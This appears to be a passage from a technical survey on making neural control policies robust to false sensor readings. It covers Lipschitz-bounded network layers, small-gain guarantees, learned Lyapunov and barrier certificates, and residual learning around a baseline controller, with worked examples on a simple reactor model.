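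*Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) compares several formulas that turn an unconstrained matrix M into such a W, so training can update M with ordinary gradient steps.

| Layer | Formula | Singular values of W |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral normalisation | W = M/‖M‖ | largest is 1, others may be far smaller |
| Almost-orthogonal | W = M·D, where D is diagonal with entries Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ \|MᵀM\|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2) | at most 1, mostly close to 1 after training |
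| Cayley (square M) | W = (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z), with Z = M − Mᵀ | all exactly 1 |

If M is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, spectral normalisation gives singular values of 1 and 0.5, while the almost-orthogonal formula gives 1 and 1. Four such spectrally normalised layers in sequence shrink the weaker direction to a sixteenth of its size. A Cayley layer with two inputs is a rotation, so it preserves the length of every input.

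Even with perfect layers, the product of norms can be a loose bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. The CARRL example used a small network, h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = max(s, 0) and h₂ = max(s − 1, 0). Its output rises with slope 1 between s = 0 and s = 1 and is flat elsewhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The weights into the two units are 1 and 1, and those out of them are 1 and −1. Both weight matrices have norm √2, so the product is 2. The product is too large because it doesn't account for the two units cancelling each other when both are active. Building this function from two units while constraining layer norms therefore requires L = 2. At L = 1, the steepest slope this shape can have is 0.5.

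A tighter test considers the layers together. For one hidden layer, with weights U into it and Y out of it, the bound L holds if some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries makes

2Λ − (ΛUUᵀΛ + YᵀY)/L

free of negative eigenvalues. In the example, take Λ = I and L = 1. UUᵀ has 1 in every position, YᵀY has 1 on the diagonal and −1 off it, and their sum is exactly 2I. The expression is zero, so the test confirms the true constant. According to Wang and Manchester, no known bound that a computer can find in polynomial time is more accurate than this test. Earlier methods for enforcing it during training became slow at around 1,000 units, and the sandwich layer removes this bottleneck:

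h_out = √2·Aᵀ·Ψ·σ(√2·Ψ⁻¹·B·h_in + b).

Here σ is the activation function, b is a bias vector and Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. A Cayley transform produces A and B such that the rows of [A B] are orthonormal.

The layer has Lipschitz bound 1. If the input changes by a vector q of length 1, each unit multiplies the change it receives by some factor j between 0 and 1. Ψ and Ψ⁻¹ cancel, so the output changes by 2·Aᵀ·J·B·q, where J has the factors on its diagonal. The component of this change along any direction p of length 1 is the sum over the units of 2·j·u·v, where u and v are the unit's entries in A·p and B·q. Each term is at most (u + v)²/2, so the sum is at most half the squared length of A·p + B·q. The condition on the rows of [A B] limits that squared length to |p|² + |q|² = 2, so the output changes by at most 1.

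Wang and Manchester also prove the converse, that every network that passes the test for a given L can be written with sandwich layers. Individual weight matrices may have norms above 1, as in h₁ − h₂. After training, one can multiply the matrices out and run the result as an ordinary network without extra computation.

### What the bound gives in closed loop

If a policy with Lipschitz constant L outputs zero for a zero reading, π(0) = 0, then the size of its action is at most L times the size of the reading at every step, so its gain is at most L. A designer can ensure π(0) = 0 by subtracting the network's output at zero, which leaves the Lipschitz bound unchanged. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses this shift for a different kind of network. If the plant is stable with gain g and L·g is below 1, the small-gain theorem bounds the state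 by L·g/(1 − L·g) times the largest sensor error.

This closed-loop guarantee holds for every network that satisfies the Lipschitz bound, including a half-trained one, so it requires no analysis of the trained weights. *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (2021) trains a network to make a robot behave like a reference model, and calls a known Lipschitz constant critical for guaranteeing stability.

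For the stable reactor with a = 0.8, whose gain is 5, the guarantee applies for L below 0.2. It gives nothing for the unstable example plant, where a tight bound does harm. Suppose the true deviation x is at least ε and the thermometer reads ε too low. The policy receives x − ε and can push the temperature down by at most L·(x − ε). The next deviation is therefore at least

1.2·x − L·(x − ε),

which is larger than x whenever x is below L·ε/(L − 0.2). For L between 0.2 and 1.2, the deviation climbs to that value or beyond, whatever the network computes inside. For L of 0.2 or less, it climbs forever.

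| Bound L | Stable plant (a = 0.8): amplification is at most | Example plant (a = 1.2): amplification is at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 1 | no limit |
| 0.15 | 3 | no limit |
| 0.25 | no guarantee | 5 |
| 0.5 | no guarantee | 1.67 |
| 1.2 | no guarantee | 1.2 |

The middle column holds for every policy with the bound. The right-hand column gives the best result possible for any policy that acts only on the current reading, and the controller u = −L·y achieves it. On the stable plant, a smaller L is always safer against false readings. On the unstable plant, a smoother policy can make the loop less robust. Capping L at 0.25 raises the amplification from 1.2 to 5, and with a cap below 0.2 the reactor runs away even if the thermometer is accurate.

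The cap on a policy's slope also cannot be too low for walking robots, which fall over without control. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid with a penalty on slopes above the cap. They set the cap to 2.0 because it was close to the minimum, and lowering it further "would directly lead to control instability".

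### The pendulum and Pong experiments

The 2024 study by Barbara, Wang and Manchester appears to have been the first to compare different Lipschitz-bounded layers in deep reinforcement learning. In its pendulum task, described in the first section, the network that withstood the attack used sandwich layers with L = 4. Barbara and colleagues chose layer sizes that gave the Lipschitz-bounded and ordinary networks about the same number of adjustable weights. They tuned the training settings only on ordinary networks, which if anything favoured those networks.

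They also tested a delay of two samples, or 0.1 seconds. The ordinary network could not hold the pendulum upright, while the bounded one could. For each value of L, they trained ten policies from different random initial weights and tested them from 1,024 random starting states. Robustness to both delays and attacks improved smoothly as L fell, until at L = 3 closed-loop performance suffered. They explain that the best policy for this task has sharp boundaries, so a very smooth network cannot approximate it closely. The upright pendulum is also unstable, so the policy needs some minimum slope to hold it.

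Barbara and colleagues used gradient descent through a differentiable simulator to search for the sensor errors that reduced the reward most, over four windows of 50 samples. The Lipschitz bound of L = 4 guarantees only that a sensor error of size 0.11 changes the torque by at most 0.44 N·m at each step, when the motor's limit is 1 N·m in either direction. The study did not prove that the pendulum stays up under the worst sequence of such errors.

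The second task was the video game Pong, where the policy receives grayscale images and a perfect score is 21. The study compared an ordinary network with four kinds of bounded network, each at values of L from 5 to 100. The table shows a selection of the results. "Measured slope" is the steepest change that a search found, so the true Lipschitz constant lies between it and L. The last column is the average size (ℓ2 norm, per image) of the smallest attack that made the policy lose.

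| Layers | L | Measured slope | Score without attack | Smallest attack that beats it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | not tested |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Almost-orthogonal | 20 | 7.62 | −9.28 | not tested |
| Almost-orthogonal | 100 | 17.4 | 8.85 | 42.3 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 154 |
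| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

The spectrally normalised and almost-orthogonal policies lost at every L of 20 or less. A sandwich policy with L = 10 scored 19.5, nearly as much as the ordinary network, and beating it took an attack more than ten times larger. It also withstood almost twice as much random noise (35.0 against 18.7). At L = 5, the sandwich policy's score dropped to 17.5, though Barbara and colleagues suspect those networks had not finished training.

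Looseness of the Lipschitz bound explains only part of the difference between layers. A spectrally normalised network with L = 20 had a measured slope of only 6, less than a third of its bound. But the sandwich network with L = 10 had nearly the same measured slope and performed much better. At L = 100, the two kinds of network had almost equal measured slopes, yet the sandwich network scored higher and was harder to attack. The Cayley policy at L = 10 was closer to its bound than the sandwich policy but played worse. Barbara and colleagues attribute the sandwich layers' advantage to the wider range of functions they can represent for the same L.

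The attack sizes in Pong are also measurements. Because the game is not differentiable, the attacker changed each image to alter the network's output as much as possible, without planning ahead to affect the game's score. An attacker that planned ahead might have won with smaller errors. The Lipschitz constant L gives a more modest guarantee. If the network assigns each action a score and the policy takes the highest, an error of size ε can change the gap between two scores by at most √2·L·ε. With L = 10 and a gap of 5 between the top two scores, errors below 0.35 (in the units of the network's input) cannot change the action.

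### Two regrets that move in opposite directions

Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, studied how much a Lipschitz bound worsens performance when the best policy is known. An expert controls the plant, and a learner copies the expert's actions as closely as possible with a Lipschitz constant of at most L. They measured two regrets. The ordinary regret is the learner's cost minus the expert's, from the worst starting state and with exact readings. The disturbance regret is how much the learner's own cost rises when its readings are wrong.

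In the main experiment, a simulated vehicle followed a path in the plane, and the expert was the optimal linear controller, with a Lipschitz constant of 0.51. As the learner's Lipschitz bound L rose towards 0.51, the ordinary regret fell to zero and the disturbance regret grew. Beyond 0.51 neither changed, because the learner already copied the expert exactly. With L = 0.1, the learner followed the path badly, but errors of up to 0.5 in the readings made its performance almost no worse. The same pattern appeared for a two-wheeled robot whose expert had a Lipschitz constant of 16.65.

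This is consistent with the unstable-plant example, where a smaller L made the loop more fragile, because disturbance regret compares the learner with itself. A policy that ignores its sensors has a disturbance regret of zero wherever the vehicle goes, so a low value doesn't mean that the state stays near its target.

The same paper has a theorem about the state itself. Let ε be the largest sensor error, e the largest difference between the learner's and the expert's actions within the region of interest, β the factor by which the expert shrinks the state per step, and m the most that one unit of action moves the state. If L·ε + e is small enough for the state to remain in the region, the state ends up within

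m·(L·ε + e)/(1 − β)

of the target. Tightening the bound reduces L·ε but increases e.

On the example plant, suppose the expert is the controller with k = 0.79, so that β = 0.41 and m = 1. The region extends 10 degrees either side of the target, and the thermometer may be wrong by half a degree. If the learner copies the expert exactly, the formula gives a bound of 0.67 degrees, which equals the true worst case. If the learner's Lipschitz constant is capped at 0.25, then e = 0.54·10 = 5.4 and the bound is 9.4 degrees, while the true worst case is 2.5. The theorem therefore correctly predicts that the cap makes the worst case larger, but overstates by how much.

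A loose Lipschitz bound also allows larger errors when demonstrations are scarce, because a steep network can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still be far off between them. If every state in the region lies within a distance d of a demonstrated one, the learner's error is at most (L + 0.51)·d plus its error on the demonstrations. For the vehicle with d = 0.1, the first term is 0.15 for L = 1 and 1.05 for L = 10.

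### Bounds that vary with the state

*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) points out that using a single L for every state can rule out the best policy, which may need steep slopes in a few places and gentle ones elsewhere. *LipsNet* (Song, Duan and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the bound vary with the state. Its network divides its output by the size of its gradient at the current reading, then multiplies the result by a number K that training can adjust to the state. The paper reports much smoother actions than an ordinary network gives.

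Dividing a network's output by its local slope and multiplying by K limits the local slope of the result, but the result can still jump. Suppose a network with one input computes 1 + x below zero and 1 + 3x above it. After this scaling, the output is K just below zero and K/3 just above it, so a tiny sensor error across zero changes the action by two thirds of K. Every network built from max(·, 0) units has such kinks. Sandwich layers give a global Lipschitz bound, which rules out these jumps.

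In *LipsNet++*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the successor in simulation and on a small real vehicle. Its filter layer learns which frequencies in the recent readings to keep, and its controller layer learns under a penalty on its slope. The design targets noise, and filtering can increase the worst-case amplification. Suppose the controller with k = 0.7 acts on the average of the last two readings. Errors that flip sign at every step then cancel, but the thermometer that always reads one degree high still moves the reactor by 1.4 degrees. The overall amplification rises from 1.4 to 1.77 because the controller now acts partly on old information.

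### Penalties on real robots

Most recent work on humanoids uses a penalty, whereas Barbara and colleagues built the bound into the network's layers. *DAMP* (2026), for example, adds the average of |∇ₛ log π(a|s)|² over sampled states and actions to the training loss. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise of fixed standard deviation σ to its action, this equals the policy's average squared slope divided by σ².

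A penalty on a policy's average squared slope does not bound its maximum slope. A policy with slope 1 everywhere has an average squared slope of 1, while a policy with slope 0.1 at 99% of the sampled states and slope 10 at the rest has an average of 1.01. The penalty barely distinguishes them, although a false reading where the second policy is steep could change its action ten times as much. The penalty therefore provides no Lipschitz constant L for the small-gain theorem. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) notes that the penalty has the practical advantage of working with any reinforcement-learning algorithm, although it requires second derivatives during training.

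*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) compared such a slope penalty with direct limits on joint speed, acceleration and torque. On flat ground in simulation, the average change in the upper-body actions was 4.57 for a basic policy, 1.76 with the slope penalty, 1.72 with ordinary smoothness rewards and 0.65 with the direct limits. For the legs, the slope penalty did worse than the smoothness rewards (8.75 against 5.92). Panchal and colleagues then tested the policy that used direct limits on grass, gravel and slopes with a real G1.

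He and Nakamura argue for limiting the combined stiffness of the policy and the joint servo instead of the policy's slope. On their robot, the policy sets target positions for the joints, and a fixed servo pulls each joint towards its target with stiffness Kp. The servo also reads the joint sensors, so for a single joint, an error v in the reading changes the torque by Kp·(1 − 0.25·J)·v in size, where J is the policy's slope and 0.25 scales its output. A perfectly smooth policy, with J = 0, leaves the full servo stiffness Kp in place. Reducing the combined stiffness to a fifth of Kp requires J = 3.2, which is above a slope cap of 2.0. Their penalty applies where the combined stiffness exceeds a limit that the designer sets for each direction of movement.

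In 1,024 simulated walking robots, the combined limit lowered energy use from 7.58 to between 4.8 and 5.0, depending on the setting, while the plain cap lowered it to 5.09. Both limits made the actions less jittery but the joint speeds slightly more jittery. When a 2.5 kg weight tied to the real G1's hand was dropped, the hand settled in 1.2 seconds with the combined limit and 2.4 seconds without it. When the robot stepped on soft pads, its body rotation fluctuated about half as much with the limit. These tests disturbed the robot with forces and uneven ground but did not disturb its sensor readings.

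## Learned Lyapunov and barrier certificates under sensor disturbance

A Lipschitz bound limits how far a false reading can move a policy's action, but it does not prove that an unstable plant stays under control. That proof usually needs an energy-like function V that falls along the plant's trajectories, as in the Lyapunov test for ISS. A suitable V is hard to guess for a nonlinear plant with a neural policy, so researchers train a second network to serve as V and then try to prove that it falls as required. A Lyapunov certificate is a V that falls towards the target from every state in a region, which proves that a plant starting in the region arrives at the target. A barrier certificate proves that the plant never enters an unsafe set, but not that it arrives at the target.

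### Training the policy and the certificate together

Suppose again that the reactor's heater can add or remove at most one degree per step, so full cooling can't bring the temperature back once it is more than 5 degrees above the target. The policy is now u = −0.7·y, capped at one degree in either direction. With exact readings, V = |x| certifies every start less than 5 degrees from the target, and no other V or policy could extend that range.

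Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, jointly train a policy and a Lyapunov function V. The formula for V makes it zero at the target and positive elsewhere, whatever the network's weights are. They draw a box around the target and certify the states in the box where V is below some level ρ. From each of these states, V must shrink by at least a fixed fraction κ in one step, and the next state must still lie in the box. These conditions imply that the plant never leaves the certified region and converges to the target.

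The training loss measures how badly a state breaks the conditions. Let D be the amount, if any, by which V(next) exceeds (1 − κ)·V, plus a penalty if the next state leaves the box. The loss at a state is min(D, ρ − V), or zero if that is negative. It is zero wherever the conditions hold and wherever V is at least ρ, since the proof does not cover those states. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, which would be impossible in the reactor with a box of 6 degrees either way. For a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, a search always found violations under the old condition, while training succeeded under the new one.

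Training alternates between a gradient search for the states with the largest loss, called counterexamples, and updates to the policy and V that reduce the loss on all the counterexamples collected so far. When the search stops finding any, a verifier (α,β-CROWN) checks the conditions for every state in the box, splitting the box into smaller pieces where its bounds are too loose. A bisection then finds the largest ρ that passes. The verifier is needed because a gradient search can miss violations. Yang, Dai and colleagues found that an earlier group's verification code had skipped parts of the box for a six-state aircraft, and the corrected code failed on that system.

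Other groups run the verifier during training and train on the counterexamples it finds. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does this and uses a separate proof for the area around the target, where V is almost zero and can only fall by tiny amounts that are hard to confirm numerically. If either proof fails, the algorithm rejects the policy and resumes training. Measurement noise affects only the data used to learn about the plant, and the running controller gets exact readings.

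The computation needed for verification rises steeply with the number of states. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* gives a worst-case count of the pieces a verifier must check if it uses only a Lipschitz constant. For a constant of 10, a box with sides of length 2 and a required accuracy of 0.1, the count is of the order of 80,000 for two states and 10¹⁶ for six. The paper's own verifier also uses bounds on how fast the slope changes. In one dimension, if a piece has half-width 0.1 and the slope at its centre is 1, a Lipschitz constant of 10 allows the function to drop by up to 1 from its value at the centre. Knowing that the slope changes by at most 10 per unit reduces that bound to 0.15, so far fewer pieces need splitting.

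### What a false reading does to the proof

All of this assumes that the policy receives the true state. With a reading error v of size at most ε, the example plant's next state is (a − k)·x − k·v, so with V = |x|

V(next) ≤ |a − k|·V + k·ε.

V is guaranteed to decrease only when |x| exceeds k·ε/(1 − |a − k|). For k = 0.7 this threshold is 1.4·ε, the same radius that the Lyapunov test for ISS gave with V = x². The certificate therefore proves that the reactor reaches a ball around the target and stays there, but not that it reaches the target.

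For a general plant, let L_π be the policy's Lipschitz constant, L_V the certificate's, and L_f the most the next state can change per unit change in the action.

1. A reading error of size ε changes the action by at most L_π·ε.
2. The changed action moves the next state by at most L_f·L_π·ε.
3. V at the next state therefore rises by at most L_V·L_f·L_π·ε.

V still decreases under every allowed sensor error wherever its decrease with exact readings is larger than L_V·L_f·L_π·ε. Scaling V up doesn't help, because the decrease and L_V grow by the same factor. V cannot fall by more than its current value, which is at most L_V·|x|, so the condition always fails within a radius of L_f·L_π·ε around the target.

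If V shrinks by a fraction κ per step with exact readings, as in the method of Yang, Dai and colleagues, the margin gives

V(t) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ·V(0) + L_V·L_f·L_π·ε/κ.

This is an ISS bound, with one term that depends on the initial state and decays and another that depends on the disturbance and persists. It holds as long as the persistent term is below ρ. If the certified region touches the edge of the box, the disturbed next state must also stay inside the box, which requires a separate margin. A certificate for exact readings also gives a specific amount of reading error that the policy tolerates, whereas the continuity argument showed only that a stabilising policy tolerates some.

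This amount may be small. In the reactor with the limited heater, V = |x| shrinks by at least 5% per step for deviations up to 4 degrees, so the formula allows reading errors of up to 0.05·4/0.7 = 0.29 degrees. The true limit is 2.86 degrees, ten times as much. The formula gives a lower value because it combines the smallest decrease, which occurs at 4 degrees, with the policy's steepest slope, which occurs near the target. At 4 degrees the cooling is already at its limit, so a slightly wrong reading doesn't change it.

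A verifier can avoid this looseness by treating v as an extra input and checking V(f(x, π(x + v))) directly, where f is the plant's map from state and action to next state. This adds one input dimension per disturbed sensor. The check should also exclude the area near the target, which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* does by checking the decrease only where V lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂. The plant then ends up where V is at most c₁. In discrete time, this also requires that no single step can leave that region.

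The region where the state is guaranteed to end up can be much larger than the ball where the Lyapunov function V fails to decrease. If V = x₁² + 100·x₂² and V decreases everywhere outside a ball of radius 0.1 around the origin, the smallest level set that contains the ball extends to x₁ = 1. The certificate then proves only that the state ends within distance 1 of the origin.

### Disturbing the next state instead of the reading

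In *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, Wang, Wu and Singh (2026) build a disturbance into their certificate V from the start. V is at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1.2 at every unsafe state. Outside the goal region, V must fall by a fixed amount at each step, even if the next state lands anywhere within δ (in the ℓ∞ norm) of the model's prediction. A trajectory therefore never reaches an unsafe state, and because V has a lower limit, it must enter the goal after finitely many steps. The difficulty near the target does not arise because the goal is a region around it.

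They compared standard training with three robust variants. The first searches for the worst next state by gradient steps, the second adds the margin L_V·δ to the decrease in V required during training, and the third penalises V if its Lipschitz bound exceeds a cap. The verifier Marabou then found the largest δ for which the certificate conditions held. The table gives this certified δ, averaged over five trials, and the share of simulated runs that succeeded while an attacker chose each next state to maximise V.

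| Training | Pendulum: certified δ | Pendulum: success at δ = 0.01 | Docking: certified δ | Docking: success at δ = 0.03 | Docking: success at δ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.0042 | 39% | 0.0086 | 41% | 34% |
| Worst next state | 0.0081 | 89% | 0.0124 | 51% | 17% |
| Added margin | 0.0062 | 69% | 0.0154 | 100% | 86% |
| Capped Lipschitz bound | 0.0072 | 70% | 0.0163 | 100% | 83% |

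The pendulum has two states, and the docking task, in which a small spacecraft approaches another, has four. The headline result is a certified bound up to 4.6 times larger and a success rate up to 2.4 times higher. The 4.6 comes from a single pendulum comparison, where the bound rose from 0.0015 to 0.0084, an increase of 4.6 times the original value. Averaged over five trials, the best method's bound was only about 1.9 times the standard one in both tasks. The 2.4 is the docking result at δ = 0.03. Training on the worst next state helped up to the size of disturbance used in training, but at δ = 0.05 in docking it did worse than standard training. Under random disturbances of 0.05, every method succeeded in every run, including standard training.

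These disturbances are added to the next state, while the policy sees the true state throughout. Wang, Wu and Singh name disturbed observations as future work. The second step of the margin argument converts one into the other, since a reading error of ε moves the next state by at most L_f·L_π·ε. A certificate for δ therefore covers reading errors up to

ε = δ/(L_f·L_π).

In the pendulum model, one unit of action changes the angular velocity by 8 radians per second in one step, so L_f = 8. If the policy's slope L_π were 1, the certified δ of 0.0084 would cover reading errors of about 0.001, or 0.06 degrees of angle. In docking, a force of 1 newton changes the speed of the 12 kg craft by only 0.083 metres per second in one step. With the same slope, the δ of 0.0172 certified in the corresponding comparison would cover errors of about 0.2 metres or metres per second. The certified δ for docking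 is about twice the pendulum's, but it would cover reading errors almost 200 times as large. The actual errors covered depend on the policies' slopes, which training did not limit because the cap applied only to V.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* limits the Lipschitz constants of both the policy network and the Lyapunov network V. It adds the disturbance to the plant's dynamics, with a known bound that may vary with the state, and requires V to decrease only outside a ball. One could cover sensor disturbance by setting the disturbance bound to the product of the policy's Lipschitz limit, ε, and the plant's sensitivity to its input. The tests used six simulated systems, including a cart-pole and a planar quadrotor, but did not include sensor disturbance.

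### Barrier functions that allow for a wrong reading

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) builds measurement error into the safety condition itself. The method starts from a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. At each instant, a filter changes another controller's proposed action as little as possible while keeping h from falling faster than the rate α(h). This limit shrinks to zero at the edge, so the plant can approach the edge but not cross it.

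In a continuous-time example, a reactor follows ẋ = 0.2·x + u, where x is its temperature in degrees above target and must never exceed 5. With h = 5 − x and α(h) = h, the barrier condition is u ≤ 5 − 1.2·x. If the thermometer reads one degree too low, a filter that uses the reading uncorrected allows u up to 5 − 1.2·(x − 1), and the reactor can settle at 6.2 degrees above target.

The measurement-robust condition subtracts a margin of ε times the sum of three terms: the Lipschitz constant of α(h), the Lipschitz constant of the rate at which h changes without control, and the size of the action times the Lipschitz constant of the action's effect on h. In the reactor, the third term is zero because one unit of action always has the same effect, and the margin is 1.2·ε. The filter then allows only u ≤ 5 − 1.2·y − 1.2·ε, which keeps the reactor below 5 degrees for every reading error up to ε.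 But with ε = 1 and an accurate thermometer, the filter keeps the reactor below 3.8 degrees, although 5 would be safe.

In plants where the third term is not zero, a larger action increases the uncertainty about its effect. Above some ε, no action satisfies the condition at certain states, unless the plant would be safe there without control. Dean and colleagues derive the largest error for which the condition can be met at each state, and use it to decide how to collect training data for a network or other model that estimates the state from images. Where the tolerable error is small, the model needs more training images from nearby states. Halving the part of its error that comes from noisy labels takes four times as many images.

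They tested the filter on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt within limits. With a constant error of 0.2 in the tilt reading, an ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set and the robust filter did not. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the position and tilt. In that run the largest estimation error under the robust filter was 0.201, slightly more than the assumed 0.2, so strictly the theorem did not apply. They also estimated the Lipschitz constants from the slopes between grid points, which can only underestimate them. They chose h by hand, so only the estimator was learned.

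### When the policy has to estimate the state

Sensors often do not measure the whole state, so the policy needs an estimator. Yang, Dai and colleagues were the first to verify a neural policy, a neural estimator and a Lyapunov function together. Their certificate covers both the state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of dimensions. Verification took 94 seconds for a pendulum whose angle is the only measurement. It took 8.9 hours for a planar quadrotor that measures its surroundings with six lidar beams and has four states and four estimation errors.

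The proof assumes that the angle and lidar distances are exact and only the initial state is uncertain. A reading error would affect both the policy and the estimator. If the estimator's correction changes by at most L_o per unit of reading error, an error of up to ε shifts the state and its estimation error by a combined total of at most (3·L_f·L_π + L_o)·ε. This bound replaces L_f·L_π·ε in the margin, so a certificate with an estimator tolerates less reading error for the same decrease in V.

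Xie, Krupa and Bemporad (2026), in *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers*, include measurement error. They simulate a chemical reactor with two states, temperature and concentration, and the controller receives only the concentration, with an error of up to 0.04. A small network with memory learns to imitate a slow, optimisation-based controller and its estimator, and the Lyapunov function V is trained at the same time. V may rise for one step as long as a weighted sum of its values over two steps falls. They prove that the closed loop has practical input-to-state stability if this condition holds along every possible trajectory, up to an allowance for the measurement error.

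They then checked the condition on 150,000 random runs and found no violation, which implies with 99.9999% confidence that at most one random run in 10,000 would break it. The sensor errors in those runs came from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. A sensor that reads 0.04 too high for a whole run is within the theorem's bound but would almost never occur in such a sample, so the result does not cover the worst case. Training the controller together with V did improve it. In a test where the imitated controller was deliberately short-sighted, all the controllers succeeded from the same 1,208 of 2,000 starts, and only the network trained with V succeeded from another 101.

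*Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that a matrix inequality can give a proof that holds for all states, but that solving it is extremely difficult when the estimator is a large network.

### Certificates with a disturbance gain

Instead of fixing ε and proving arrival at one ball, a designer can ask for a certificate that covers a range of disturbance sizes. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, do this for networks of agents such as vehicle platoons, drone formations and microgrids. For a single agent their condition is

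V(next) ≤ γ·V + ψ·|d|,

where d is the disturbance, γ is below 1 and ψ is a gain. The example plant with k = 0.7 satisfies it with γ = 0.5 and ψ = 0.7 if d is the reading error, and ψ/(1 − γ) gives the familiar amplification of 1.4. With several agents, the right-hand side also contains the neighbours' V, and the coefficients must add up to less than 1. Disturbances then don't grow as they pass along a platoon. The verifier checks one agent at a time and reuses certificates for agents with the same structure, so the cost depends mainly on the size of one agent and its neighbourhood.

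Zhou and colleagues model the plant with a network and subtract a fixed margin from the right-hand side of the condition to cover the network's error. At the target with d = 0, this would require V to be negative, so the condition can hold only outside some neighbourhood of the target. Basu, Dey and Jagtap (2025) have the same problem in *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems*. They certify that two trajectories of an unknown plant approach each other, up to a term for the difference between their inputs. They check the conditions with a margin on pairs of sampled states and use Lipschitz constants to extend them to all states. The margin cannot hold for two identical states, because the distance between them is already zero, so a sound version would have to leave out pairs that are very close together. They tested the method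 on a one-state system and a DC motor.

The table lists the largest or most demanding test in several of these works.

| Work | Test | Disturbance | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang, Dai and colleagues | Quadrotor with lidar, 8 dimensions | none | proof, 8.9 hours |
| Wang, Wu and Singh | Docking, 4 states | next state | proof |
| Dean and colleagues | Segway | reading | theorem, with estimated constants |
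| Xie and colleagues | Chemical reactor, 2 states plus controller memory | reading | 150,000 random runs |

None of these works yet combines a computer-checked proof of a neural certificate with bounded sensor error. Verification is already slow for a plant with a dozen states and exact readings, and checking the errors directly would roughly double the number of inputs if every state had its own sensor.

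## Learned corrections around a robust baseline controller

A designer who already has a controller with a proven bound can keep it and let a neural network adjust its actions. In residual reinforcement learning the action is

u = K(y) + c,

where K is a fixed baseline controller and c, the learned correction, is the output of a network. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the network. For the training algorithm the baseline is simply part of the plant, so any standard method works and the baseline can even be a hand-written program with no gradient.

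Two groups published the idea independently in December 2018. In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) tested it on six simulated robot-arm tasks. In one, the arm had to drag a block to a target with a hook while random noise corrupted the reported positions of both objects. A hand-written controller that was nearly perfect without noise succeeded about 15% of the time with it, and a network trained from scratch made no progress. The controller plus a learned correction reached about 80%. Silver and colleagues set the network's last layer to zero at the start so that training would begin from the baseline's behaviour, which should keep a good baseline from getting worse. But the success rate dropped early in training before it recovered, and a similar drop could cause damage on a real plant.

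In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) trained a correction to a hand-designed controller on a real arm that had to insert a block between two standing blocks. The hand-designed controller alone succeeded in 20 of 20 trials when the standing blocks were aligned, but in only 2 of 20 when they were turned by 20 degrees in random directions. Adding a correction learned in about three hours raised that to 15 of 20. The correction also learned to cancel a constant offset in the actuator. Johannink and colleagues suggest it could do the same for a biased sensor, but it would cancel only the bias present in training, not one that an attacker introduces later. *From Imitation to Refinement* (2024) added corrections to a baseline that was itself a learned policy.

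Neither of the 2018 papers proves that the combined loop is stable. Johannink and colleagues note that a well-designed baseline makes the robot's own positioning errors shrink exponentially, but only without the learned part. On the example plant with k = 1, a learned correction of c = 0.9·y reduces the effective k to 0.1, which is too low to keep the reactor from running away.

### Clipping the correction

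The simplest repair is to clip the correction so that its size never exceeds some ρ. On the example plant with k = 1,

x(t+1) = 0.2·x(t) − v(t) + c(t).

The correction now acts like an external disturbance of size at most ρ. If |x| ≤ 1.25·(ε + ρ), the next state has size at most 0.25·(ε + ρ) + (ε + ρ) = 1.25·(ε + ρ). A reactor whose state starts in this interval therefore stays there, whatever the network outputs.

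The bound also holds for any error in sensors that only the network uses. If the network has a camera and the baseline has only the thermometer, an attacker can replace the whole image without changing the bound, because ε covers only the thermometer's error.

The guarantee weakens as the network is allowed larger corrections. With ε = 1, the bound is 1.25 degrees for ρ = 0, 2.5 for ρ = 1 and 5 for ρ = 3. Even with a perfect thermometer (ε = 0), the bound is 1.25·ρ degrees, because the network could hold the reactor that far off target forever. For other baseline gains k, the bound is (k·ε + ρ)/(1 − |1.2 − k|).

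| Baseline k | Bound for ε = 1 | Largest ρ that keeps the reactor within 5 degrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.79 | 1.34 + 1.69·ρ | 2.16 |
| 1.0 | 1.25 + 1.25·ρ | 3.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 + ρ | 3.8 |

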